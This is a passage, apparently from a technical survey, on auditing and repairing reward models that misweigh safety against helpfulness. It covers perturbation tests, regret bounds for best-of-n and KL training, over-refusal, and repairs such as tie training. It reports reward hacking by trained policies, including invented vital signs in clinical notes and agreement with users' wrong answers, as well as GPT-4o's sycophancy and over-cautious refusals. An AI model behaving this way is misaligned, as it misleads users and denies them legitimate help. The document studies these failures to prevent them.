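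They also used the measures during training, giving less weight to comparisons whose margins depend on presentation. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%, and on its safety part from 80.5% to 88.7%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 1.1 points. But when they measured sensitivity only once, before training the smaller model, its overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. The sensitivity measured for a comparison can differ between versions of the model, so an auditor has to repeat the edits after every retraining.

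#### Is the change more than chance?

When an edit lowers some margins and raises others, the average change could be due to chance. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) check for this in *Reward Auditor* with a permutation test. For each comparison, they compute how much the edit changes the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. If the edit has no systematic effect, each change is as likely to be positive as negative, so they flip the signs at random many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If 4 of 999 random versions are at least that extreme, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

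A perfectly stable reward model tested on ten unrelated kinds of edit, with a 5% significance threshold for each, would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues adjust their thresholds to limit false alarms.

One study tested 26 reward models with five edits to the prompt, such as typing errors or a random web link, and five edits to the responses, such as synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation. On the chat part of RM-Bench, translating the responses significantly reduced confidence in the right answer for 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. The models were more robust on maths and code than on chat and safety. Part of the drop may be justified, because translating or rewording may have made some responses worse. Even so, an auditor who rewrites a response to make it safer should expect the new wording alone to change the score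 somewhat.

Zang and colleagues report effect size as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This measures how consistent the change is more than how large it is. A drop of one to three percentage points in every comparison can give a bigger effect size than an average drop of ten points that varies widely. Changes that matter in policy training can also be hard to see in probabilities. If an edit cuts a margin from 8 points to 5, the predicted probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, so an auditor should report the change in margin as well.

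The test is one-sided, so it flags only losses of confidence. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when the responses were longer or had Markdown formatting, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49. It therefore passes the test, although the increased confidence suggests that presentation influences the score.

### Edits that change safety

All these edits concern presentation, and a good one leaves safety and helpfulness unchanged. An edit that changes safety usually changes helpfulness too. For example, removing the pin-by-pin instructions from the answer to the locked-out tenant makes it less useful to both a burglar and the tenant, so the change in score combines the two effects.

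A few edits change helpfulness or safety almost independently of the other. In an answer about opening a locked door, a tip on picking the lock without leaving scratches would help a burglar but hardly help a tenant. Suggesting a call to the landlord first would help the tenant without helping a burglar. For other edits, the auditor can let both qualities change, have people rate how much each one changed, and use several edits together to estimate how heavily the reward model weights each quality.

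The numbers in the following example are invented. Raters compare four edited versions of the full answer with the original, without seeing the reward model's scores.

| Edit to the full answer | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tip on leaving no scratches | +1 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Cut the suggestion to ring the landlord | 0 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Cut the list of tools and sizes | +1 | −1 | +0.7 |
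| Replace the instructions with a general explanation and advice on finding a locksmith | +2 | −1 | +2.8 |

The auditor fits

change in score = a × change in safety + b × change in helpfulness

by least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. The result is a = 1.9 and b = 1.1, an exchange rate of 1.7. These weights predict every change in the table to within 0.1 points. With only four edits, the 95% interval for the exchange rate is still wide, from about 1.2 to 2.2, but it excludes the labellers' rate of 3 in the earlier two-weight example. If that were the developer's target, this reward model would give safety too little weight on this prompt.

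Suppose the auditor adds a flat refusal, which raters judge 3 units safer and 4 units less helpful than the full answer. The fitted weights predict that the score will rise by 3 × 1.9 − 4 × 1.1 = 1.3, but it rises by 3.0. Refitting the weights with all five versions gives an exchange rate of 2.7, close to the target. An auditor who included the refusal from the start could easily conclude that the reward model was fine.

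To explain the extra 1.7 points, the auditor could add the refusal's apologetic opening to the full answer and change nothing else. If the score rises by about 1.6 points, most of the refusal's advantage comes from its wording, and a policy could raise its score by the same amount by apologising before a dangerous answer. If the score doesn't change, the exchange rate may differ for large changes, or the raters may have underestimated how safe the refusal is.

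The estimated exchange rate depends on the ratings as well as the scores. If the raters had judged that cutting the landlord suggestion cost two units of helpfulness instead of one, the four edits would give an exchange rate of 2.7 instead of 1.7. A real audit therefore needs several raters and dozens of prompts, with a separate estimate for each topic. It should also include a few paraphrases that change neither quality. If a paraphrase typically moves the score by half a point, a 0.7-point change after an edit is weak evidence of how the model weighs either quality.

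### Predicting a range of scores

Edits show how a reward model weighs safety and helpfulness, but not whether the labels it was trained on agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with *distributional preference learning*, which trains a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, covering the values that different labellers or objectives might give it. This method requires the original comparisons and a new training run, so an auditor who has only the finished reward model can't use it.

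In one version, each response gets a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. Training maximises the probability of the labels in both.

The labels don't record how widely opinions of a response vary, so the model has to infer this from several comparisons. If labellers split 60 to 40 on a single pair, the gap between the mean scores and the spread around them could both be small, or both could be ten times as large. But if a response beats an excellent answer 45% of the time and loses to a poor one 45% of the time, a wide distribution of scores can explain both results, while a single score cannot. In real data most responses appear in few comparisons, so the model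 has to generalise from similar texts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data in which a hidden yes-or-no variable affected only some of the options. The model gave wide distributions to those options and not to the others. For the Anthropic data, they summarise the spread with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

A value of 1 means that the responses themselves account for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean more hidden context.

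| Training comparisons | r², normal version | r², fixed-scores version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the combined data, so the method detected that the labels followed two objectives without being given that information. But the two versions give very different values for the same data. An r² of 0.53 alone doesn't show whether there is a problem, because one version gives that value for both objectives combined and the other gives it for harmlessness alone. The measure is useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

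A wide distribution for a pair is a reason to read the responses. The pair may involve a tradeoff between objectives, but careless labelling or disagreement over style could also widen the distribution. More data of the same kind won't necessarily narrow it, because the spread represents disagreement that would persist even with unlimited comparisons.

A narrow distribution is harder to interpret. If nobody judged the answers to provocative prompts by helpfulness, the labels on those prompts contain no conflict, and the model can predict a narrow distribution even though no labeller weighed the tradeoff. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced conflict into their data by relabelling half of the comparisons under the opposite objective. The method would probably find less conflict in the original labels, where the prompt usually reveals the objective.

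They also used the distributions to make the reward model more cautious, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. The model then preferred harmful responses to adversarial prompts much less often, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. Scoring each response at the middle of its range did not help. The cautious method would also lower the score of any disputed response, including a good answer to a request that only sounds dangerous. The experiment did not test for over-refusal.

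### Looking inside the model

The most demanding tests need access to the reward model's internal activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text. Tanwar and Atanasova ran such tests on their 54 small reward models. For each objective, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data and set them to zero, a technique called *ablation*. The effect is clearest on XSTest, which contains both dangerous requests and safe requests that sound dangerous.

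| Training data | Neurons | Accuracy where refusal is right | Accuracy where an answer is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | Intact | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Harmlessness only | Ablated | 71.2% | 32.8% | 52.0% |
| Helpfulness only | Intact | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Helpfulness only | Ablated | 27.5% | 70.1% | 48.8% |
| Both | Intact | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
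| Both | Ablated | 52.4% | 61.0% | 56.7% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for one objective support it and suppress the other. In the single-objective models, however, ablation moved both average accuracies towards 50%, which suggests a simpler explanation, that it weakened a blanket preference for one kind of response. These models could hardly tell dangerous requests from safe ones even before ablation. The mixed models are more informative because they had some ability to do so and lost most of it after ablation.

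About half of the neurons that mattered for either objective mattered for both, compared with a 30% overlap when neurons were drawn at random from the same layers. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective never lowered scores by more than 1.2 points. With half the neurons shared, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but that is not enough to explain the difference on harmlessness.

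To find out what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova used *activation patching*. They ran a text through a single-objective model, copied the activations of the chosen neurons into the mixed model, and measured how its accuracy changed. A test scored +1 if copying from the helpfulness model and copying from the harmlessness model changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, too close to zero to show much.

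They interpret this as two objectives competing for the same neurons. The result shows that these neurons influence the ranking, which analyzing scores alone could not establish. But one source model nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, so neurons that carried a general preference between the two would produce opposite changes even without such competition. The method also requires all three models, trained from the same starting point. An auditor with only one finished reward model can ablate neurons but has no source model to patch from.

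#### Information a model has but does not use

*Probing* is less invasive because it leaves the reward model unchanged. The auditor trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a quality such as safety from the reward model's internal representation of a response. This requires access to the model's internals and a few thousand rated responses. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that applies probing to several dimensions of preference.

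A successful probe shows that the representation contains information about safety, but the score may not depend on that information. For example, if the representation consists of two numbers, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the final layer multiplies them by 0 and 1 respectively, a probe can recover the safety number perfectly even though it has no effect on the score. To show that the score depends on safety, the auditor has to change the safety number and see whether the score changes.

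Some reward models produce separate outputs named "safety", "helpfulness" and so on, then combine them into one score. Whether each output matches its name also needs checking, and the choice of test data can make a good output look bad. Suppose a safety output always identifies the safer response, and it is tested on comparisons of which half are labelled for harmlessness and half for helpfulness. If the safer response is the more helpful one in only half of the helpfulness comparisons, the output matches just 75% of the labels. A fair test of the safety output uses pairs of responses that differ in safety but are equally helpful.

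The probe can also be confounded. If safe responses are nearly always the helpful ones in its training data, a probe for safety may have learned to detect helpfulness instead, and testing it on similar responses will not reveal the mistake. An auditor should check it on tradeoff pairs, where one response is safer and the other is more helpful.

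## From ranking errors to the behaviour of the trained model

All these tests measure a reward model on preselected responses. In training, the policy writes its own responses and moves towards the ones that score highest. A reward model that misranks one pair in twenty may therefore do almost no harm, or it may spoil nearly every answer to a borderline request, depending on whether the responses it overrates are the ones that score highest.

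### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy generates four kinds of response to the tenant who asks how to pick a lock. The correct score uses the labellers' weights from the two-weight example, (3, 1). The confounded score uses (2, 2), the weights fitted to dominance pairs alone.

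| Response | Share of responses | Safety | Helpfulness | Correct score | Confounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled instructions with a tip on avoiding detection | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 48% | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Careful partial answer | 20% | 3 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Full answer | 2% | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The two scores disagree only when the full answer meets the refusal or the partial answer, which are the two tradeoff pairs. If we draw two responses of different kinds at random, we get one of those pairs 4.3% of the time, so the confounded model ranks 95.7% of such pairs correctly. Best-of-n sampling with its scores gives these results:

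| n | Picks that are full answers | Average confounded score | Average correct score | Average correct score when the correct weights pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 8% | 8.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 16 | 28% | 10.5 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 64 | 73% | 11.5 | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| 256 | 99% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 |

At first, selection helps almost as much as it would with the correct weights, because it removes garbled answers and flat refusals. True quality peaks at about n = 9. By then most samples contain a partial answer, and the main choice left is between a partial and a full answer, which the confounded model gets wrong. The average score it gives the selected answers keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

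Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. If training reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, the policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The full answer's confounded score is 2 points higher than the partial answer's, so training multiplies the odds of a full answer against a partial one by exp(2/β). With the correct score, it would multiply them by exp(−3/β). The penalty limits how far the policy moves but can't reverse the direction. Full answers make up 8% of responses at β = 4, 17% at β = 2, 41% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.5. A strong penalty also preserves faults that training should remove. At β = 4, the policy still flatly refuses the tenant 41% of the time.

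At β = 1, about 95% of the pairs drawn from the trained policy whose responses differ in kind are one of the two misranked tradeoffs. The reward model ranked 95.7% of pairs correctly before training but now ranks only about 5% correctly, because the policy has mostly stopped writing the responses that made the comparisons easy. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons from before training would still be 95.7%.

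The error in this example is at the top of the ranking, where it does the most harm. If the reward model had instead ranked two kinds of bad answer in the wrong order, training would have steered the model away from both, and the error would have had very little effect.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

*Regret* is how much less true reward a policy earns than a better policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how regret depends on n when the reward model is imperfect. Let e² be the average squared error of the scores on responses from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling can pick a response only if it is among the n drawn from the starting policy, so it picks each response at most n times as often as that policy writes it. The average squared error on the picked responses is therefore at most n × e², and the average error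 is at most e√n.

Huang and colleagues' bound on regret has two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of responses sampled, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows as e√n, where e is the reward model's typical error. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 allows a loss of about 0.1 at n = 100 and of 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000. They also construct cases where regret grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If the policy writes a certain response 1% of the time and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0, this adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, but a sample of 100 includes that response 63% of the time.

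The theorem assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range and that error is measured on the starting policy's own responses. It proves that bad cases exist, but not that they are typical of reward models. In a test on school maths problems with a public reward model, accuracy did rise and then fall as n grew.

For training with a KL penalty, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a related bound. Let h be the true reward and r the learned one. If training reaches the exact optimum, then

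regret ≤ (1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of (h − r).

Regret here includes the KL penalty. The variance is over a set of test responses, so an error that is the same for every response doesn't count. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often a policy produces a response to how often that response appears in the test set. The maximum is over all responses and over the policies trained on r, on h, and on every mixture of the two. If the trained policy often writes something that the test set almost never includes, the factor is large and a small measured error guarantees little about regret.

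In the lock example at β = 1, testing on the starting policy's responses gives a coverage factor of about 21, because full answers rise from 2% to 41%. The bound on regret is 25, while the actual regret is 1.7. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying possible failures than for predicting their size.

Making an error rarer gives little protection. Suppose bad responses start with a share ε and the reward model scores them γ points above good ones. Training multiplies their odds by exp(γ/β), so they make up more than half of the output once γ/β exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε). That threshold is 4.6 when ε is 1% and 6.9 when ε is 0.1%, so a fault that is ten times harder to find in a random test needs only about 50% more optimisation pressure to dominate.

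#### Two measured cases

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions where the user voices belief in a wrong answer. The policy could give either the right answer or the user's. They told the judge, a language model, to reward agreement. It overrated the wrong answers, and optimising the policy against it raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 true labels on the policy's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and their labels gave no information about the fault.

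In their other experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored notes for completeness, and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes that the small model wrote before training, when it rarely invented vital signs. After training, the completeness score was higher, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and a separate quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563. GPT-5.6 Terra gave that rating because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

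#### What a different penalty changes

A KL penalty lets the probability of a response grow exponentially with its score. Huang and colleagues study a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead, which makes the probability grow only in a straight line:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that this achieves the best regret that any method can guarantee from the same information, up to a constant, if the developer chooses β well. With a KL penalty, there are cases where no choice of β achieves it. Best-of-n sampling falls short too, even at the ideal n.

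In the lock example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.9 gives 87% partial answers and 13% full ones. The average correct score is 10.6, compared with at most 10.1 for any KL penalty and 10.3 for best-of-n. A better penalty reduces the damage from a wrong exchange rate but doesn't correct the rate. The confounded score still ranks the full answer first, and with a small enough β the policy produces only full answers.

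### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy

Two studies of this question seem to disagree. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B by randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the others as imperfect substitutes. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward a policy gained by training on a substitute.

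Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that improvement for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Substitute reward models with 70% to 80% accuracy kept improving the policy when measured against one version of the true reward, but nearly all of them made it worse after a point when measured against another.

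They also found that comparing five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation with policy quality. Overall calibration error hardly predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes a more realistic test. The researchers used nine leading reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, trained one policy on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes in blind comparisons of the policies. Of all the measures they tried, accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

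With nine policies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and picking the best of many measures inflates the estimate. Four of the nine policies scored below the model they started from, but the drops were small and within the margin of error.

The two findings are compatible. Across many reward models, the more accurate ones usually produce better policies, but the regret theorems show that a single accurate model can still produce a bad policy, depending on where its errors fall. Accuracy can therefore be the best available predictor of policy quality, yet a developer still cannot use it to tell which of two 85% accurate models will produce the worse policy.

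The training methods also matter. DPO trained the policies on responses that the starting model had already written, so they had less opportunity to find responses that the reward models overrate. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, which gives a policy the most opportunity to find such responses.

Other results fit this account. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores give a rough signal of policy quality at the low end, but policies trained with reinforcement learning were about equally good for reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts. *R-Align* (2026) found that, for reward models that write out their reasons before choosing, accuracy alone predicted policy quality weakly, while a score that also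 checked the reasons reached a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. This is some evidence that a reward model can choose correctly for the wrong reason and then mislead the policy.

None of these experiments isolates reward model errors on tradeoffs between safety and helpfulness. Random label flips add noise unrelated to either, and the study with human votes removed unsafe prompts. Accuracy probably predicts the trained model's behaviour less well when reward models share a systematic error on these tradeoffs, because the held-out comparisons contain so few of them.

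### Over-refusal and unsafe compliance

The lock example ended in unsafe compliance because the exchange rate was too low. A rate that is too high can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the partial answer is slightly less safe than a refusal, scoring 2.5 on safety instead of 3. With the correct weights, the partial answer still beats the refusal by 9.5 to 9. With an exchange rate of 5 and weights that again sum to 4, the refusal wins by 10 to 9.7.

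This second failure takes much less optimisation. Nearly half the starting responses are refusals, so best-of-4 sampling already picks a refusal 93% of the time, whereas it took best-of-64 sampling to pick the full answer 73% of the time. This fits Bai and colleagues' explanation that their early policies were over-cautious because a flat refusal is easy to learn.

Over-refusal includes more than outright refusals. The policy may also bury an answer in warnings, tell the user to consult a professional about something trivial, or give an answer too vague to use. Unsafe compliance can likewise come with a disclaimer. An auditor who counts only responses that open with an apology will miss much of both problems.

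One reward model can cause both failures at once. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from an experiment where the training data covered only some categories of harm. The reward model gave a high score, 3.91, to advice on dumping toxic chemicals without getting caught. When a military recruiter asked how to trick people, it gave −3.69 to a reply that told the recruiter to get their informed consent. The starting policy was unlikely to write the first reply and fairly likely to write the second, so training would push it the wrong way on both. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

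An average over the two kinds of failure can easily stay flat. Consider three policies with invented error rates:

| Policy | Refuses safe requests | Complies with dangerous requests | Errors, equal mix | Errors if 1% of requests are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After training that undervalues safety | 2% | 18% | 10% | 2.2% |
| After training that overvalues safety | 18% | 2% | 10% | 17.8% |

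The policy that complies with nearly twice as many dangerous requests appears unchanged on a test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous requests, and looks much better on ordinary traffic. A developer needs to measure both error rates, compliance with dangerous requests and refusal of safe ones, on responses that the trained policy has written.

### Agents that move along one line

If training only changes the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness, a policy should gain one by losing some of the other. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that pattern in language models that act through simulated tools. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks, and AI judges score each run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's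 metformin dose but doesn't say by how much. An agent that guessed the new dose scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while one that asked for the dose scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut used DPO to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, helpfulness alone, both together, and one after the other in each order. Across all of these, the changes in safety and helpfulness fell along a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). About 84% of the gain from safety training survived later helpfulness training, but safety training wiped out nearly all of the gain from earlier helpfulness training.

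Training on both objectives together produced another point on the line, even though better strategies existed. An agent that first uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts typically scores 3 on both objectives, and the training data included runs from models that did well on both. Safety and helpfulness had almost no correlation across the runs used for training (R² = 0.01), so the line doesn't come from the scoring alone.

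Plaut does not settle the cause, but suggests that it could be a limitation of DPO or a shortage of data for the joint training. Plaut included a pair in the joint training set only if the better run led by at least 2 points on the average of the two scores. On scales from 0 to 3, that requires a lead of at least 1 point on each. Every pair was therefore a dominance pair, and none showed how to weigh safety against helpfulness. This could help explain where on the line the models ended up, but not why they stayed on it, since such pairs should favour runs that do well on both.

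The study covers one benchmark and four fairly small models, and DPO has no separate reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about confounded reward models. It does show that adding both objectives to the training data doesn't guarantee a policy that is better at both.

### Two cases from OpenAI

Developers rarely publish what went wrong with a reward in a real product, but OpenAI has done so twice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

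OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. The words are a spurious feature and not a safety tradeoff, because reducing their use didn't require giving up anything valuable.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the text it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become training examples and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. If a reward model's mistakes on one kind of borderline request spread in the same way, testing the policy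 only on that kind of request would understate the damage.

The earlier case is closer to a tradeoff. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In effect, the update changed how far the model would sacrifice other qualities for a user's approval.

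In aggregate, OpenAI's offline evaluations had been generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the user results. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

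## Repairing the data, the model or the training objective

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it still had the previous one. A developer whose reward model has misranked tradeoffs from the start has no good version to restore, and has to change the data, the model or the training objective. Each repair fixes only some faults.

### Collecting the missing comparisons

The direct remedy for scarce tradeoff pairs is to collect more. The developer can write borderline prompts and obtain responses to them, as an auditor would for a test set, then ask people which response is best overall. The number needed is modest. In the two-weight example, suppose the exchange rate can differ between 20 topics, each with 500 dominance pairs. Adding 56 tradeoff pairs per topic, or 1,120 in all, would give an estimate of a − b for each topic with a standard error of about 0.23. The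 pairs should vary in how much safety and helpfulness are at stake, so that the estimate depends less on the assumed formula.

A policy trained on the faulty reward model is a good source of tradeoff pairs. In the lock example, only 2.7% of random pairs from the starting policy are tradeoffs. After training on the confounded score at β = 1, the share rises to 49%, because the policy now mostly writes partial and full answers. Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons every week from the latest versions of Llama 2's chat model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those in its training data. New responses help with tradeoffs only if the labellers weigh both safety and helpfulness.

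If labellers received different instructions for different types of prompt, people should judge each type under both objectives. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, replacing a tenth of the data in this way helped their adversarial design much more than their simplest design. Touvron and colleagues mixed 10% helpfulness data into the training set of their safety reward model and found that this helped especially on pairs where both responses were safe.

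Judging prompts under both objectives fixes the lack of overlap but does not determine how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. On a tradeoff pair, the two labels correctly favour different responses, so someone still has to judge which response is better overall.

### Writing pairs that differ in one quality

Instead of waiting for useful pairs to turn up, a developer can have a language model write them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that does this in four steps:

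1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a response, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites the response to make one of those qualities better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The better version gets the preferred label.
3. It pairs existing responses with an unrelated question. Neither response answers that question, so the pair counts as a tie.
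4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

Ordinary and rewritten pairs use the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie with score gap m, the loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest when m = 0. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the data. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models.

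| Base model | Safety: ordinary | Safety: RRM | Safety: Crome | Hard chat: RRM | Hard chat: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.0% | 49.3% | 53.6% |

Crome improves safety accuracy by 6 to 11 points over RRM but does slightly worse on hard chat comparisons for two of the three models. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66% on these safety comparisons, so part of the gain could come from a stronger bias toward refusals. But in best-of-n sampling, harmful prompts succeeded less often with Crome than with the other reward models, while the refusal rate on harmless prompts was about the same, which makes that explanation less likely.

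The method teaches a reward model that a quality matters, but not how much. Suppose it produces 1,000 correctly labeled pairs that differ by one unit in safety alone and 1,000 that differ by one unit in helpfulness alone. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the fitted exchange rate is 1. If the number of safety pairs rises to 3,000, the rate rises to 1.18. The number of pairs of each kind that the developer happened to write therefore sets the rate, unless the original comparisons contain enough tradeoffs to correct it. Automatic labels also lack the human mistakes that could reveal something about the rate.

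The third step also needs care with safety data. Instructions for making a poison do not answer a question about baking bread, but they are still dangerous. Labelling the instructions and a refusal as a tie would train the reward model to score them equally despite the danger.

### Training on ties

Ties can also remove a spurious feature without unrelated questions. Moya and colleagues take two equally good responses that differ in spurious features, label one at random as preferred, and add the pair to the ordinary data. They don't change the loss function.

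Suppose two answers are equally good and the preference label is random, but the reward model scores the longer answer 2 points higher. If the label favours the longer answer, training widens the gap with a strength of σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. If it favours the shorter one, training narrows the gap with a strength of σ(2) ≈ 0.88. On average, training shrinks the gap until it reaches zero.

How far the spurious weight falls depends on the ordinary comparisons, which push it back up. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the mixed data, v₀ the average squared difference in the spurious feature in those comparisons, and v₁ the same average in the ties. For small score differences and a spurious feature uncorrelated with the causal ones, the average slope is zero when (with β = 1)

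α(−μ_s/2 + v₀θ_s/4) + (1 − α)v₁θ_s/4 = 0.

The ties add no μ_s term because their labels are random. Solving for θ_s and dividing by its value without ties gives

remaining share of the spurious weight = αv₀ / (αv₀ + (1 − α)v₁).

In the earlier example with μ_s = 0.08 and v₀ = 1, the spurious weight was 0.16. If ties make up 30% of the data and differ in the spurious feature as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight falls to 0.11. If the ties' average squared difference is five times as large, the weight falls to 0.05. Moya and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the formula gives an upper limit on the remaining weight when the spurious feature is correlated with causal ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the first set of ties would leave 46% of the original weight, compared with 70% under the formula.

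Ties also help when enough ordinary data would eventually remove the spurious weight. The 5,000 highly correlated hotel comparisons separated the weights only about as well as 100 uncorrelated ones would have, and 100 ties with typical differences constrain the spurious weight at least as well.

#### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on the small language model that chose between hotels. Each tie was a pair of hotels with nearly equal value but very different irrelevant details, such as lobby size and building age.

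| Training data | Details track value, as in training | Details unrelated to value | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training with ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed, with no loss on familiar data. The ties also added training pairs, but the extra data alone does not explain the improvement, because the same number of ties with less contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy only to 77%.

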